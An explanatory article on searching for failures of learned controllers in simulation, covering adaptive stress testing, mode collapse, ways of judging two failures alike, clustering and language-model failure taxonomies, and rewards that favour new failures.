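# Finding diverse failure modes of learned controllers and describing them interpretably

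## What is a failure mode, and why does a search keep finding the same one?

A controller is the part of a machine that turns sensor readings into actions, such as braking in a car or a command to climb in an aircraft. A learned controller, usually a neural network, gets this mapping from training rather than from rules written by an engineer. A formal proof of safety has to account for every possible run of the system, which is hard to do for large networks in complicated surroundings. Engineers therefore test these controllers in simulators. Because a mature system rarely fails, they use search algorithms to steer the simulation towards failure.

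Searches for failures in learned controllers work well enough, but they tend to find the same failure repeatedly. Each result is a long list of numbers from which an engineer can learn little about the cause. Research on finding different kinds of failure and describing each kind in readable terms has developed mainly in aircraft collision avoidance, simulated driving and robotics.

### The loop, the disturbances and the failures

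The thing being tested is a closed loop. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) describes the loop for a car. A perception system estimates where the car is relative to other road users, a planner picks a short-term path, and a tracking controller issues throttle, brake and steering commands. Those commands move the car, which changes what its sensors detect next. A small perception error may disappear at the next step or grow into a collision, and the only way to find out is to run the whole loop. The *system under test* is the controller together with the vehicle or robot it controls, and everything else in the simulator is the environment.

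A test acts on the environment through disturbances, such as a pedestrian's acceleration, a gust of wind, or an error in a measured distance. The sequence of disturbances over a whole run is the *disturbance trajectory*, written x. It can be long; for example, noise on six sensor readings over 200 time steps makes a trajectory of 1,200 numbers. Engineers use data or expert judgement to build a probability model, p(x), that assigns each trajectory a likelihood. The usual assumption is that the disturbances are the only source of randomness in the simulation, so the same x always produces the same run. The trajectories that end in failure form the failure set, E.

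Both p and E rest on human choices. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026), a test method for simulated highway driving, counts a collision only if the other car kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. It discards the rest on the ground that the other car drove recklessly and the controller was not at fault.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification searches for any x in E. Most-likely failure analysis searches for the x in E with the highest p(x). Failure probability estimation estimates the total probability of E.

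### Adaptive stress testing

The standard method for finding the most likely failure is adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out in full. Its objective fits on one line:

maximise p(x) subject to x ∈ E

The search maximises probability because failure is nearly always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve across the road too late for any controller to avoid it. A search that ignored p(x) would return many such cases.

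Lee and colleagues turn the objective into a reinforcement learning problem in which an adversary picks one disturbance at each time step. The reward at each step is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so the sum over a run is the logarithm of the whole trajectory's probability. The adversary also receives a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure, or a penalty equal to the *miss distance*, how far the system stayed from failing, if it ends safely. This penalty guides the search toward failure before it has found one.

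The method needs very little access to the system. The team applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system, which were compiled software with a hidden internal state. Their search controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator, and it restored an earlier state by replaying the seeds that had led there. It tracked the best sequence found so far and returned only that sequence at the end.

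### Two ways to fail, one answer

A small example shows what the objective leaves out. Suppose a run has only two disturbances, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one). The system fails if x₁ exceeds 3 or if x₂ falls below −3.2. About one run in 490 fails.

The density at a point is proportional to exp(−(x₁² + x₂²)/2), so the most probable failure is the failing point nearest the origin, which is (3, 0), at the edge of the x₁ region. The most probable failure in the x₂ region is (0, −3.2). The density at (3, 0) is higher by a factor of e^0.62, or about 1.9, so a perfect run of adaptive stress testing returns only (3, 0).

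The x₁ region holds a probability of about 0.00135 and the x₂ region about 0.00069. If an engineer repairs the reported fault so that large values of x₁ no longer cause failure, the system will still fail about once in 1,455 draws. These failures come from the x₂ region, which the test never reported and which held a third of the original failure probability. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) point out in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* that engineers and policy-makers need to know the possible kinds of failure and their likelihoods, both to decide which to work on and to estimate the risk of deployment.

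A longer list, ordered by probability, fills up with near-copies of the most probable failure before it reaches a different one. For example, the failure at (3.1, 0.5) is a near-copy, but its density is a fifth higher than that of (0, −3.2). Any number of other points around (3, 0) also have a higher density than every point in the x₂ region.

Peak density is also a poor guide to how much a region matters. If a large x₁ in the example caused failure only when x₂ was within 0.1 of zero, the most probable failure would stay at the same point with the same density, but its region would shrink to a narrow strip with less than a sixth of the x₂ region's probability. A search for the single most likely failure would still return that point.

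### Why the search stays where it is

The objective explains only part of the repetition, and the rest comes from how a search learns. In the example, a run near the origin misses failure by 3 in the x₁ direction and 3.2 in the x₂ direction, so the miss-distance penalty pulls the search towards x₁ from the start. Every failure earns the same bonus, and once the search reaches one, as Lee and colleagues put it, "all optimization effort is spent towards maximizing the path likelihood". No part of the reward encourages the search to leave a route that works. Beard and Baheri (2022) call the result "excessive exploitation of known failures" in *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems*.

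An experiment with equally probable failures separates the two causes. Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, used a two-dimensional problem whose two failure regions are mirror images, so the objective favors neither. They also tested a pendulum that can topple left or right. To score each method, they collected 1,000 true failures by brute-force simulation and measured the share that lay close to a failure the method had found. Adaptive stress testing scored below one half on both problems. Once a policy has learned to push the pendulum left, it earns no extra reward for learning to push it right.

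The gap grew on harder problems in the same study. For a simulated lunar lander with noisy position and orientation readings, 91% of the runs that adaptive stress testing generated after training ended in failure, yet those failures lay close to only 3% of the true ones. For a ground collision avoidance system on an F-16 fighter, the share was 0.2%, although the failure rate varied so much between repetitions that some probably found almost no failures. Delecki and colleagues looked for separate clusters in the F-16 disturbances and found none. A search can therefore miss most failures even when they all belong to one group, because it returns copies of one point within a broad region.

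Machine learning researchers call this *mode collapse*, and it also happens with methods other than adaptive stress testing. *Multimodal Safety-Critical Scenarios Generation for Decision-Making Algorithms Evaluation* (2020) describes a toy landscape with four separate regions, where a sampler guided only by the risk score easily gets stuck in one.

Until recently, nearly all of this evidence came from simple academic controllers. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and noise is added to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Ordinary random simulation produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. An adversary trained with adaptive stress testing for 1,000 runs caused a collision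 in 94.6% of 300 evaluation runs, at a computing cost of about two cents per collision. The same adversary caused a collision in all 200 runs with the cut-in point moved by five metres.

This method is very effective at showing that the truck can fail, but Warner and colleagues report that it is prone to mode collapse, with all the failures following one similar pattern. These collisions had an average log-probability of about −2,870, against −1,491 for the far fewer collisions found by a rival method, which samples from the failure distribution. Part of the noise was also unnecessary, because the adversary shifted the other vehicle's apparent position to the right before the collision, when only a shift to the left was needed. Limited computing time restricted the team's tuning, and better settings might have improved the results. Still, the search kept producing one pattern that worked,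 even though it fell well short of the maximum of its objective.

### Failure modes

The engineer in the toy example did not find a second *failure mode*. A failure mode is a set of failures that happen in the same way, under a stated measure of similarity. The two regions in the example are natural modes because each has its own cause and fixing one leaves the other in place.

The idea has a counterpart in model checking, the exhaustive exploration of a formal model of a system. A run that violates the requirement is called a counterexample, and a checker can produce more of them than anyone could read. In *Counterexample Classification*, Vick, Kang and Tripakis (2021) observe that many are redundant because they describe the same type of violation, and propose dividing all of them into a finite number of classes for the user to inspect. In driving tests, Humeniuk and colleagues reduced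 roughly 200 unique failures of each of two highway controllers to about 12 patterns. In an earlier crosswalk test, reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019), all 25 failures were of one kind.

The words "under a stated measure of sameness" matter because a count of failure modes means little without knowing how the researchers decided that two failures were alike. Warner and colleagues describe their truck collisions as following one pattern, but they also report three distinct failure modes, because a clustering algorithm split the noise behind those same collisions into three groups. Both descriptions can be true, since they describe the data at different levels of detail.

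### Precision and coverage of a description

Once a search has found some failures, an engineer wants a short description of what they have in common. Two numbers measure how good the description is. Its *precision* is the probability that a trajectory matching it ends in failure, P(failure | match). Its *coverage* is the probability that a failed trajectory matches it, P(match | failure). In both cases, trajectories follow p(x).

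The toy example gives exact values for several candidate descriptions:

| Description | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ above 3 | 100% | 66% |
| x₁ above 2.5 | 22% | 66% |
| x₁ above 3.5 | 100% | 11% |
| x₂ below −3.2 | 100% | 34% |
| x₁ above 3, or x₂ below −3.2 | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2.5 captures almost no additional failures, because hardly any fall between the two values. It also greatly reduces precision, because most of the probability above 2.5 falls in that range. Raising the threshold to 3.5 keeps precision perfect but excludes most of the failures.

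Which error matters more depends on how the description is used. A precision of 22% is about a hundred times the base rate of failure, which is enough for someone who wants to collect failing runs efficiently. But the description is misleading as an explanation of the cause, because nearly four in five of the runs that match it are safe.

Coverage is harder to measure than precision. We can estimate precision by simulating trajectories that match the description and counting the failures. Measuring coverage also requires knowing about failures that don't match, and a collapsed search doesn't find any. In the toy example, every failure that adaptive stress testing finds has x₁ above 3, so the description "x₁ above 3" appears to cover all failures, but it actually covers 66% of the failure probability. The literature also uses "coverage" for other quantities, such as how evenly a set of tests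 fills the space of possible disturbances. Here it always means the share of failure probability that a description covers.

### Signal temporal logic

The descriptions in the table compare a single number with a threshold. But real disturbances and vehicle movements are signals that change over time, and their order and timing often decide the outcome. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about such signals.

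The smallest unit of a temporal logic formula is a comparison at one moment, such as "speed above 10". The words *and*, *or* and *not* combine comparisons into conditions, and temporal operators specify when a condition must hold. "Always" (written □) requires a condition to hold at every moment, "eventually" (◇) at one moment or more, and "until" (U) requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. Each operator can have a time interval, so ◇[0,100] (distance < 10) means that the distance is below 10 at some point in the next 100 seconds.

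The survey by Corso and colleagues gives a requirement from aviation, where h is the horizontal and v the vertical distance between two aircraft in feet:

□[0,∞) ¬(h < 500 ∧ v < 100)

The formula means that, from now on, the aircraft are never less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. A violation is a near mid-air collision. One aircraft can pass directly over the other without violating the formula if they are at least 100 feet apart vertically.

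Operators can also be nested. Maler and Ničković give the example of a signal whose absolute value must drop below 1 within 600 time units after a trigger and stay there for at least 300. The requirement after the trigger is ◇[0,600] □[0,300] (|x| < 1), an "always" inside an "eventually".

Each trajectory either satisfies a formula or violates it. *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals* (Donzé and Maler, 2010) describes a numerical version of this test, the robustness value, which measures how far a trajectory is from the border between satisfying and violating the formula. Positive values mean that the trajectory satisfies the formula.

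STL formulas have two uses in this field. As a requirement, a formula defines the failure set E as the runs that violate it. As a description, a formula picks out the runs that fail in a particular way. The requirement alone cannot separate these ways of failing. *Counterexample Classification against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that violations of a single formula may have different causes and point to different defects. For example, a rule from *Dynasto* picks out collisions in which, at some moment before impact, the other car was ahead in the same lane, closer than the safe distance, and braking. "The cars collided" would match all of those runs, along with every other kind of crash.

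## When do two failures count as the same?

A rule such as "the other car was ahead and braking" picks out one kind of crash only because someone decided that the other car's braking matters and its colour doesn't. Every claim that a test found diverse failures depends on such a decision. For example, Corso and colleagues counted their 25 crosswalk failures as one kind because a pedestrian caused each one by walking up to a car that had already stopped. They could have counted 25 kinds if they had sorted the same runs by the pedestrian's exact path.

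Researchers have compared failures by the disturbances that produced them, the paths the vehicles took, a few numbers or events that summarise the behaviour, the controller's internal activity, and the cause. Two failures can be identical by one of these measures and very different by another.

### Disturbances

The disturbance trajectory is the easiest thing to compare, because the test already stores it as a list of numbers. The simplest measure is the Euclidean distance between two failures' lists, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between their entries.

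This works badly on long lists. Suppose the earlier system, which fails if x₁ exceeds 3 or x₂ falls below −3.2, has 1,200 independent disturbances in each run, and the other 1,198 have no effect. Two failures from the x₁ region are typically about 49.0 apart, and two from different regions about 49.2 apart. Both distances vary by about 1 by chance, so the irrelevant disturbances hide the difference between the two modes.

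Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which a set of trajectories varies most. It describes each trajectory by its position along those directions, which takes fewer numbers than the full trajectory. Warner and colleagues applied PCA to their truck collisions before sorting them into three clusters. They then converted the centre of each cluster back into a full noise trajectory and ran it in the simulator. These trajectories caused failures in every scenario the team tried.

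The replay is good evidence that each cluster captures a way to make the truck crash, but weaker evidence that the three ways are different, since all three noise patterns may trigger the same mistake in the planner. The summary also loses a lot of detail. For noise in the direction of travel, the first three components account for only 40% of the variation.

Warner and colleagues also conclude from the components that noise matters most just before the collision. But PCA measures how much the noise varies between runs, which can differ from how much it affects the outcome. If every collision needed the same push at the same moment, PCA would give that push no weight, because it subtracts the average across runs before measuring variation.

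### Paths through space

Quite different noise can lead to the same swerve, which is a reason to compare the resulting paths instead. Corso and colleagues use a distance that works even when one run has more recorded points than the other. It cuts each path into n consecutive segments and averages the points in each segment to get a centroid, c. It then measures the distance between matching centroids and averages the n results:

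D(τ₁, τ₂) = (1/n) · Σᵢ ‖c₁ⁱ − c₂ⁱ‖

Suppose one pedestrian's path has four points, (0,0), (0,2), (0,4) and (0,6), in metres. Another pedestrian's path has six: (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (3,4), (3,5) and (3,6). With n = 2, the first path has centroids (0,1) and (0,5), and the second has (0,1) and (3,5). The distances between matching centroids are 0 and 3 metres, so the distance between the paths is their average, 1.5 metres.

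Averaging can hide a short but decisive difference. If two paths agree in nine segments out of ten and lie 3 metres apart in the last, the average distance is only 0.3 metres. A quick swerve to the left and back to the right can also cancel out within a single segment.

Centroids can also hide differences in speed. For example, a car might drive along a straight 40-metre road and hit a pedestrian at the end. In one run it travels at 10 metres per second, and the simulator records it at 5, 15, 25 and 35 metres. In another it travels at half that speed, and the simulator records it every 5 metres from 2.5 to 37.5 metres. With n = 2, both runs have centroids at 10 and 30 metres, so the distance between them is zero. Yet the two failures may need different repairs, because the fast car may have seen the pedestrian but lacked the room to brake, while the slow car may never have detected the pedestrian.

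Dynamic time warping, a long-established method for comparing sequences, doesn't need segments. It matches the points of the two paths in order, allows one point to match several, and chooses the matching with the smallest total distance. It is designed to compare shapes regardless of timing, so it doesn't solve the problem with speed. For the fast and slow runs, it gives an average distance of 2.5 metres per matched pair, which comes only from the spacing of the recorded points and shrinks if the simulator records more often.

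The two methods do differ when a car pauses. Suppose the fast car waits at 15 metres for four seconds, so its recorded positions are 5, 15, 15, 15, 15, 15, 25 and 35. Dynamic time warping matches all five points at 15 metres to the single one in the uninterrupted run, so the distance is zero. The segment method puts four points in each half, which moves the centroids to 12.5 and 22.5 metres and gives a distance of 5 metres. Dynamic time warping is therefore a poor choice if hesitation before the crash is a symptom of the fault.

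One remedy is to include speed in the comparison. Humeniuk and colleagues do this to remove duplicates from their highway failures. They describe each failure with 24 numbers, which give the relative positions and the speeds of the two cars over the last eight time steps before the collision. Two failures count as duplicates if their lists of numbers are closer than a threshold. The team set this threshold using about 100 scenarios that people had already compared.

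### Behaviour descriptors and events

A behaviour descriptor is shorter still. An engineer might describe each crash by the speed at impact and the angle between the two cars. Distances between such descriptors are easy to interpret, but they don't reflect differences in anything the engineer left out.

Humeniuk and colleagues found positions and speeds too sensitive for grouping failures into modes, because two cut-ins with slightly different sideways offsets could appear distinct. For grouping, they used rules in signal temporal logic to translate each run into a sequence of event codes, one per time step: 6 if the other car cuts in ahead, 7 if it slows down in the same lane, 999 for the collision, and 0 if nothing notable happens. They compared the sequences by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.

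Even under edit distance, a crash with the roles reversed can be closer to the original than one with the same events but an earlier collision. In the sequence 0 0 0 6 0 0 0 0 999, the other car cuts in (6) and a collision (999) follows five steps later. Changing the 6 to a 2, the code for the tested car cutting in, takes one edit, while moving the original collision three steps earlier takes three.

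### Internal activity and causes

The measures so far don't use the controller's internals. An engineer with access to a neural network's internals can instead check whether two failures involve similar activity inside it. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues study HUDD and SAFE, two tools that group the images on which a network fails. Only HUDD uses the network's internals. In *Gradient Clustering for Subtyping of Prediction Failures*, Henn, Sakamoto and colleagues group the errors of medical imaging models by their gradients, which describe how the model's parameters would have to change to reduce each error.

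Such measures can connect failures that look unrelated from outside. But people have to look at the images in each group to interpret the numbers, and many test teams have no access to the model's internals. Both studies also concern predictions from images, where one error doesn't lead to the next as it can in a control loop.

Engineers usually want to compare failures by cause. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes three ways the driving software Apollo failed in simulated tests with pedestrians. Sometimes it did not detect the pedestrian for at least a second. More often it alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In one case it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. All three failures involved a pedestrian, but the first was a failure of perception, the second of planning and the third of prediction.

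Sorting failures by cause requires a rule for cases where one error leads to another. For example, a robot may grip an object slightly off-centre and then drift from its planned path because of the bad grip. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, classifies each failed trial by its earliest causal error, which in this example is the bad grip. Annotators replayed the logs and videos of every failure and refined the categories until they could apply them consistently. This method gives each failure one clear label, but a person has to review each one.

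### From distances to clusters

Reviewing every failure is impractical when a search returns hundreds, so researchers let an algorithm group them first. The engineer first chooses the features that describe each failure and a way to measure the distance between failures. If one feature is a speed in metres per second and another is a gap in centimetres, the gap will dominate the distance unless the engineer rescales both.

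A clustering algorithm then forms the groups. The most common one, k-means, starts with k provisional centres. It assigns each failure to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Hierarchical clustering starts with each failure in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, which produces a tree that the engineer can cut at any level.

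The engineer also has to choose the number of clusters. Suppose six crashes have impact speeds of 4, 5, 6, 14, 15 and 16 metres per second. The sum of squared distances to the cluster centres is 154 with one cluster, 4 with two and 2.5 with three. Two is a reasonable choice because a third cluster reduces the sum only slightly. But k-means will return however many clusters the engineer requests, and the right number is seldom this clear in real data.

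Humeniuk and colleagues used a third kind of algorithm. They linked each failure to its nearest neighbours by edit distance, with stronger links between more similar failures, then used the Leiden algorithm to find groups with many links within them and few between them. They used about 100 scenarios that people had sorted into seven groups to set the number of neighbours and to tune the distance measure so that the clusters matched this sorting. The 12 or so failure modes they found per controller therefore partly reflect which scenarios those people considered similar.

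The Leiden clustering algorithm was chosen partly because it places every failure in a group, whereas density-based methods leave many outliers for someone to inspect by hand. This saves work, but it can also hide a rare failure in a group it barely resembles, and in safety testing that failure may be the most important one.

Finally, someone has to look at examples from each cluster. The team watched videos and found that the tested car changed lanes with too little clearance, failed to brake for a slowing car ahead, or merged so closely in front of the other car that the other car rear-ended it. Only the second controller moved to avoid the other car and then changed lanes into it.

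These explanations came from the people watching. A cluster is only a list of runs that lie close together under the chosen distance, and the algorithm never compares them with runs that ended safely. In the first stage of these highway tests, for example, both cars always started at 25 metres per second on a two-lane road. Every failure from that stage has these features in common, but so does every safe run, so they explain nothing. (Decision rules, by contrast, come from comparing failures with safe runs.)

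### Explaining first and clustering afterwards

Vision-language models, which take in images and produce text, make it possible to reverse the order by first explaining each failure and then grouping the explanations. In *REFLECT*, Liu, Bahety and Song (2023) had already used a language model to explain individual robot failures from a summary of camera, sound and robot-state data. They also created RoboFail, a dataset of failed robot tasks.

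Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Enhancing Robot Safety via MLLM-Based Semantic Interpretation of Failure Data*, extended this from single failures to whole collections. A later version of the paper has the title *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*. Their method has three steps:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives a handful of frames from the end of each recording. It describes the scene and the agent's behaviour, and then proposes a reason for the failure.
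2. A reasoning model, OpenAI's o4-mini, reads all the proposed reasons together and sorts them into named groups, each with a description and keywords. It does this several times with differently worded prompts, and a further step merges the results.
3. The reasoning model assigns each failure to one of the groups, or marks it as an outlier if none fits.

The team tested the method on RoboFail, on 1,500 dashcam videos of collisions and near misses from the company Nexar, and on collisions of a simulated robot navigating an office building.

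RoboFail comes with eight failure modes defined by experts, so discovered groups can be compared with them numerically. A language model scored how similar each discovered group was to each expert mode, from 0 to 1. "Cluster precision" takes each discovered group's highest score with any expert mode and averages these over the groups. "Taxonomy coverage" takes each expert mode's highest score with any discovered group and averages these over the modes. Both metrics measure similarity, not the probability of failure or a share of failures. The main baseline was BERTopic, a standard tool that clusters texts by their vocabulary and meaning, with and without a language model to name its groups.

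| Method | Cluster precision | Taxonomy coverage | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTopic | 0.785 | 0.625 | 0.696 |
| BERTopic with language-model names | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Gupta and colleagues, single run | 0.818 | 0.900 | 0.849 |
| Gupta and colleagues, merged runs | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.958 |

Merging several runs gave the best result, but a single run had a lower combined score than BERTopic with language-model names, so much of the advantage comes from merging. The scoring also looks generous, because that BERTopic version scored 0.875 for covering eight distinct expert modes with only four groups, which had labels such as "Robot planning failures" and "Robot task failures". A more demanding test is whether the method assigns individual failures to the right groups. The method reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrong assignments) of 85.5% on this test, against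 32.4% for picking the group with the most similar text embedding.

All the methods in the table worked from the same written explanations. The experiment shows that a reasoning model sorts explanations well, but it doesn't show whether writing explanations first works better than clustering the images directly.

On the dashcam videos, the largest groups were rear-end collisions from following too closely (35%), right-of-way violations at intersections (25%) and unsafe cut-ins or lane changes (18%). Smaller groups included poor visibility (7%) and failures to detect pedestrians or cyclists (4%). BERTopic's groups for the same explanations were much less useful. One had the keywords "white", "lane" and "sedan", and another had "silver" and "lane", so the colour of a car influenced which crashes were grouped together.

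Gupta and colleagues note that their groups closely match a list of crash types from the US Department of Transportation, although the method received no labels. This is encouraging, but such lists may well have been in the language models' training data, so the match is not quite an independent rediscovery. For the office robot, the groups included thin protruding objects, featureless walls and misjudged narrow gaps, and several matched failure types that researchers had already identified by hand.

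The first step is the weak point. A dashcam video can show that a car followed too closely, but not whether the driver misjudged the distance or was looking at a phone. If the car were automated, the same video would not show whether the fault was in perception or planning. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the models may write plausible but incorrect explanations, and a wrong explanation puts the failure in the wrong group even if the later steps work well.

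### Using the groups as a warning system

Gupta and colleagues also gave the list of failure groups to a model that predicted from recent camera images whether a collision was coming. They compared this monitor with the same model without the list, and with a video classifier trained on labelled crashes. The test used 200 videos from the Nexar collection and 200 from a different crash dataset.

| Monitor | F1, Nexar videos | F1, other dataset | Average warning time |
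|---|---|---|---|
| With failure groups | 71.4% | 77.9% | 0.61 s |
| Without failure groups | 54.1% | 69.6% | 0.47 s |
| Trained video classifier | 65.3% | 25.2% | 0.51 s |

The list improved the F1 score on both sets, and the trained classifier did much worse on unfamiliar videos. On the Nexar videos, the list raised the share of dangerous clips that the monitor caught from 43% to 71%, but it also raised the share of safe clips that set off a false alarm from 15% to 28%. Crashes are much rarer in ordinary driving than in the test set, and if one clip in a thousand led to a crash, only about one alarm in 390 would be genuine. The list may simply make the monitor more likely to raise an alarm on any clip. A comparison at equal false-alarm rates would show how much of the gain comes from the failure groups.

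Results for the office robot were similar. With the list, the monitor scored 77.2% in the familiar building, close to the 78.8% of a classifier trained for that environment. In a different building it scored 50.0%, compared with 22.4% for the classifier and 40.5% for the monitor without the list. In one demonstration, the monitor detected that the robot was about to drive into a glass door and switched it to a backup planner, which avoided the collision. The team also used the groups to decide which new training data to collect.

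### Many valid groupings

Gupta and colleagues write that a set of failures has no single correct taxonomy. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2026) makes the same point about images in general. One could sort a collection by activity, location or colour, and several of these groupings may be valid at once. A grouping is useful to an engineer if the failures in each group need the same repair, but an algorithm that is given only the failures cannot check this.

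Two other frameworks from 2026 make the criterion for sameness part of the search. *Discovering Interpretable Failure Modes of Vision Language Models* presents Revelio, which defines a failure mode as a combination of readable concepts, such as the weather and the proximity of a pedestrian, under which a model fails consistently. Each mode has a description from the start, so nobody has to interpret a cluster afterwards. The search becomes difficult, however, because even 20 yes-or-no concepts allow more than a million combinations. The descriptions also cannot include a cause that is missing from the list of concepts.

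*RoboMD*, which tests robot manipulation policies, searches a continuous space that a model has learned from images, text and a limited number of successes and failures. Nearby points in this space represent similar situations, so the method doesn't need a fixed list of concepts. However, the measure of similarity is also learned in training, and a person can't tell directly from the space what makes two situations similar.

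### Numbers that summarise diversity

Papers usually reduce the diversity of a set of failures to a single number. One common choice is the number of *filled cells*, found by dividing the range of a behaviour descriptor into a grid and counting the cells that contain at least one failure. Another is the *average pairwise distance* between failures. A third is the *nearest-neighbour distance*, the distance from each failure to the one most like it, averaged over the set.

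Each can mislead, as four small sets of crashes show. The descriptor is impact speed, divided into cells 2 metres per second wide, starting at 1 metre per second.

| Impact speeds (m/s) | Filled cells | Average pairwise distance | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 | 5 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| Five crashes at 1, five at 10 | 2 | 5.0 | 0 |
| One crash at 1, one at 10 | 2 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
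| Five crashes at 2.9, five at 3.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average pairwise distance ranks two piles of copies above ten different crashes, because it is larger when failures lie at the extremes. The nearest-neighbour distance detects the copies, but both distances are highest for the set with only two crashes. A third crash at a speed between those two would lower both distances, even if it revealed a new fault. The count of filled cells never falls when a search finds something new, but it gives the last set, where ten nearly identical crashes straddle a cell border, the same score as crashes at opposite ends of the range. A finer grid would also produce a larger count from the same data.

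Counting clusters avoids some of these problems, but it can give a different result from counting failures. In tests of their second highway controller, Humeniuk and colleagues found 31% more failures when a genetic algorithm chose the starting positions and speeds than with random choices. Across both controllers, the genetic algorithm produced only about 10% more clusters, and the difference was not statistically significant. Many of the additional failures apparently repeated known patterns.

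None of these numbers depends on how likely the disturbances are. A set of failures can fill many cells and still miss the mode that accounts for most crashes, so high diversity does not imply high coverage.

A diversity score is also less convincing when the search optimised it. A search rewarded for distance between trajectories will find distant trajectories, whether or not they involve different faults. Corso and colleagues avoided this circularity by rewarding their search for distance between trajectories but judging the results by who had caused each failure.

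## How can a stress test be rewarded for finding new failures?

An adaptive stress test repeats itself partly because its reward doesn't favor new kinds of failure. Engineers can address this most directly by changing the reward. Corso and colleagues tried two changes in their 2019 crosswalk tests. One adds a bonus for failures that differ from those already found, and the other excludes collisions in which the car did nothing wrong.

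### The standard reward

Both changes start from the same formula, which gives the adversary one of three rewards at each time step:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run has reached a failure | 0 |
| Time is up and there was no failure | −α − β × (distance between car and pedestrian) |
| Any earlier step | −M |

The adversary chooses six numbers per pedestrian at each step: two for the pedestrian's acceleration and four for the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity. M, the Mahalanobis distance of this choice, measures how unusual it is, roughly in standard deviations from the average. Corso and colleagues set α to 10,000 and β to 1,000.

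A run that fails after 50 steps with an average M of 1.5 gets a total reward of −75. A safe run that ends with the pedestrian 2 metres from the car gets −12,000, minus its step penalties. Any ordinary failure therefore scores higher than any safe run. Each metre closer to the car adds 1,000 to a safe run's reward, while the rewards for failures differ only by their step penalties.

Even the standard reward ranks failures by likelihood only approximately, because its step penalties don't match probability exactly. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, the logarithm of their probability falls with the square of M, whereas the reward falls linearly with M. A two-step run with distances of 2 and 2 has a total penalty of 4, while one with distances of 0 and 3.5 has a penalty of only 3.5, although it is about eight times less probable.

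### A bonus for unfamiliar paths

The dissimilarity reward changes the first row of the table. Instead of 0, a failure with path τ earns

(γ/μ) · Σᵢ D(τ, τᵢ)

where D is the segment-based distance between paths and τ₁ to τ_μ are the best failures found so far. This is the average distance from those failures, multiplied by a weight γ. The engineer decides how many failures the search should return, and μ is that number or the number found so far, whichever is smaller.

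Corso and colleagues tested the bonus on a single-lane road with two cars and two pedestrians. The lead car started 20 metres before the crosswalk at 11.1 metres per second, and the second car started 17 metres behind it at 12.5 metres per second. A pedestrian on each side of the road began to cross at half a metre per second. A run failed if the lead car came within half a metre of a pedestrian or if the second car came that close to the lead car. The adversary used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and spends most of its runs on the branches that have scored best. The search ran for the same number of iterations with each reward and returned 25 failures each time.

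| Type of failure | Standard reward | Dissimilarity reward |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian causes it, typically by walking up to a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| The lead car brakes too little for a pedestrian on the crosswalk | 0 | 4 |
| The second car follows the lead car too closely | 0 | 6 |

The two new types are the useful ones because both point to possible weaknesses in how the cars drive. However, the bonus doesn't account for blame, and the car still could not have avoided 15 of the 25 failures. Corso and colleagues report one batch per reward. Tree search involves chance, so the exact split could easily change in a second batch, but the difference between one type and three is harder to attribute to chance.

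Du and Driggs-Campbell (2019), in *Finding Diverse Failure Scenarios in Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Stress Testing*, also combined an augmented reward with tree search in a crosswalk scenario and found more diverse and relevant failures than with the standard reward. Both had worked on the earlier test, so their article extends that work and is not an independent replication.

### What the bonus costs

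The weight γ decides how much improbability the search will accept in exchange for novelty. Consider three failures. A near-copy of earlier ones has an average distance of 0.2 metres and step costs of 75. A different but plausible failure has a distance of 1.5 metres and costs of 150. A bizarre one, in which the pedestrian zigzags across the road, has a distance of 3 metres and costs of 1,000. Their total rewards depend heavily on γ:

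| γ | Near-copy | Different | Bizarre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −71 | −120 | −940 |
| 100 | −55 | 0 | −700 |
| 1,000 | 125 | 1,350 | 2,000 |

The search keeps returning copies of the same failure when the weight γ is small, and favours strange behaviour when γ is large. Only the middle value ranks the most informative failure first, and an engineer can't know that value in advance. Corso and colleagues don't report the γ they used.

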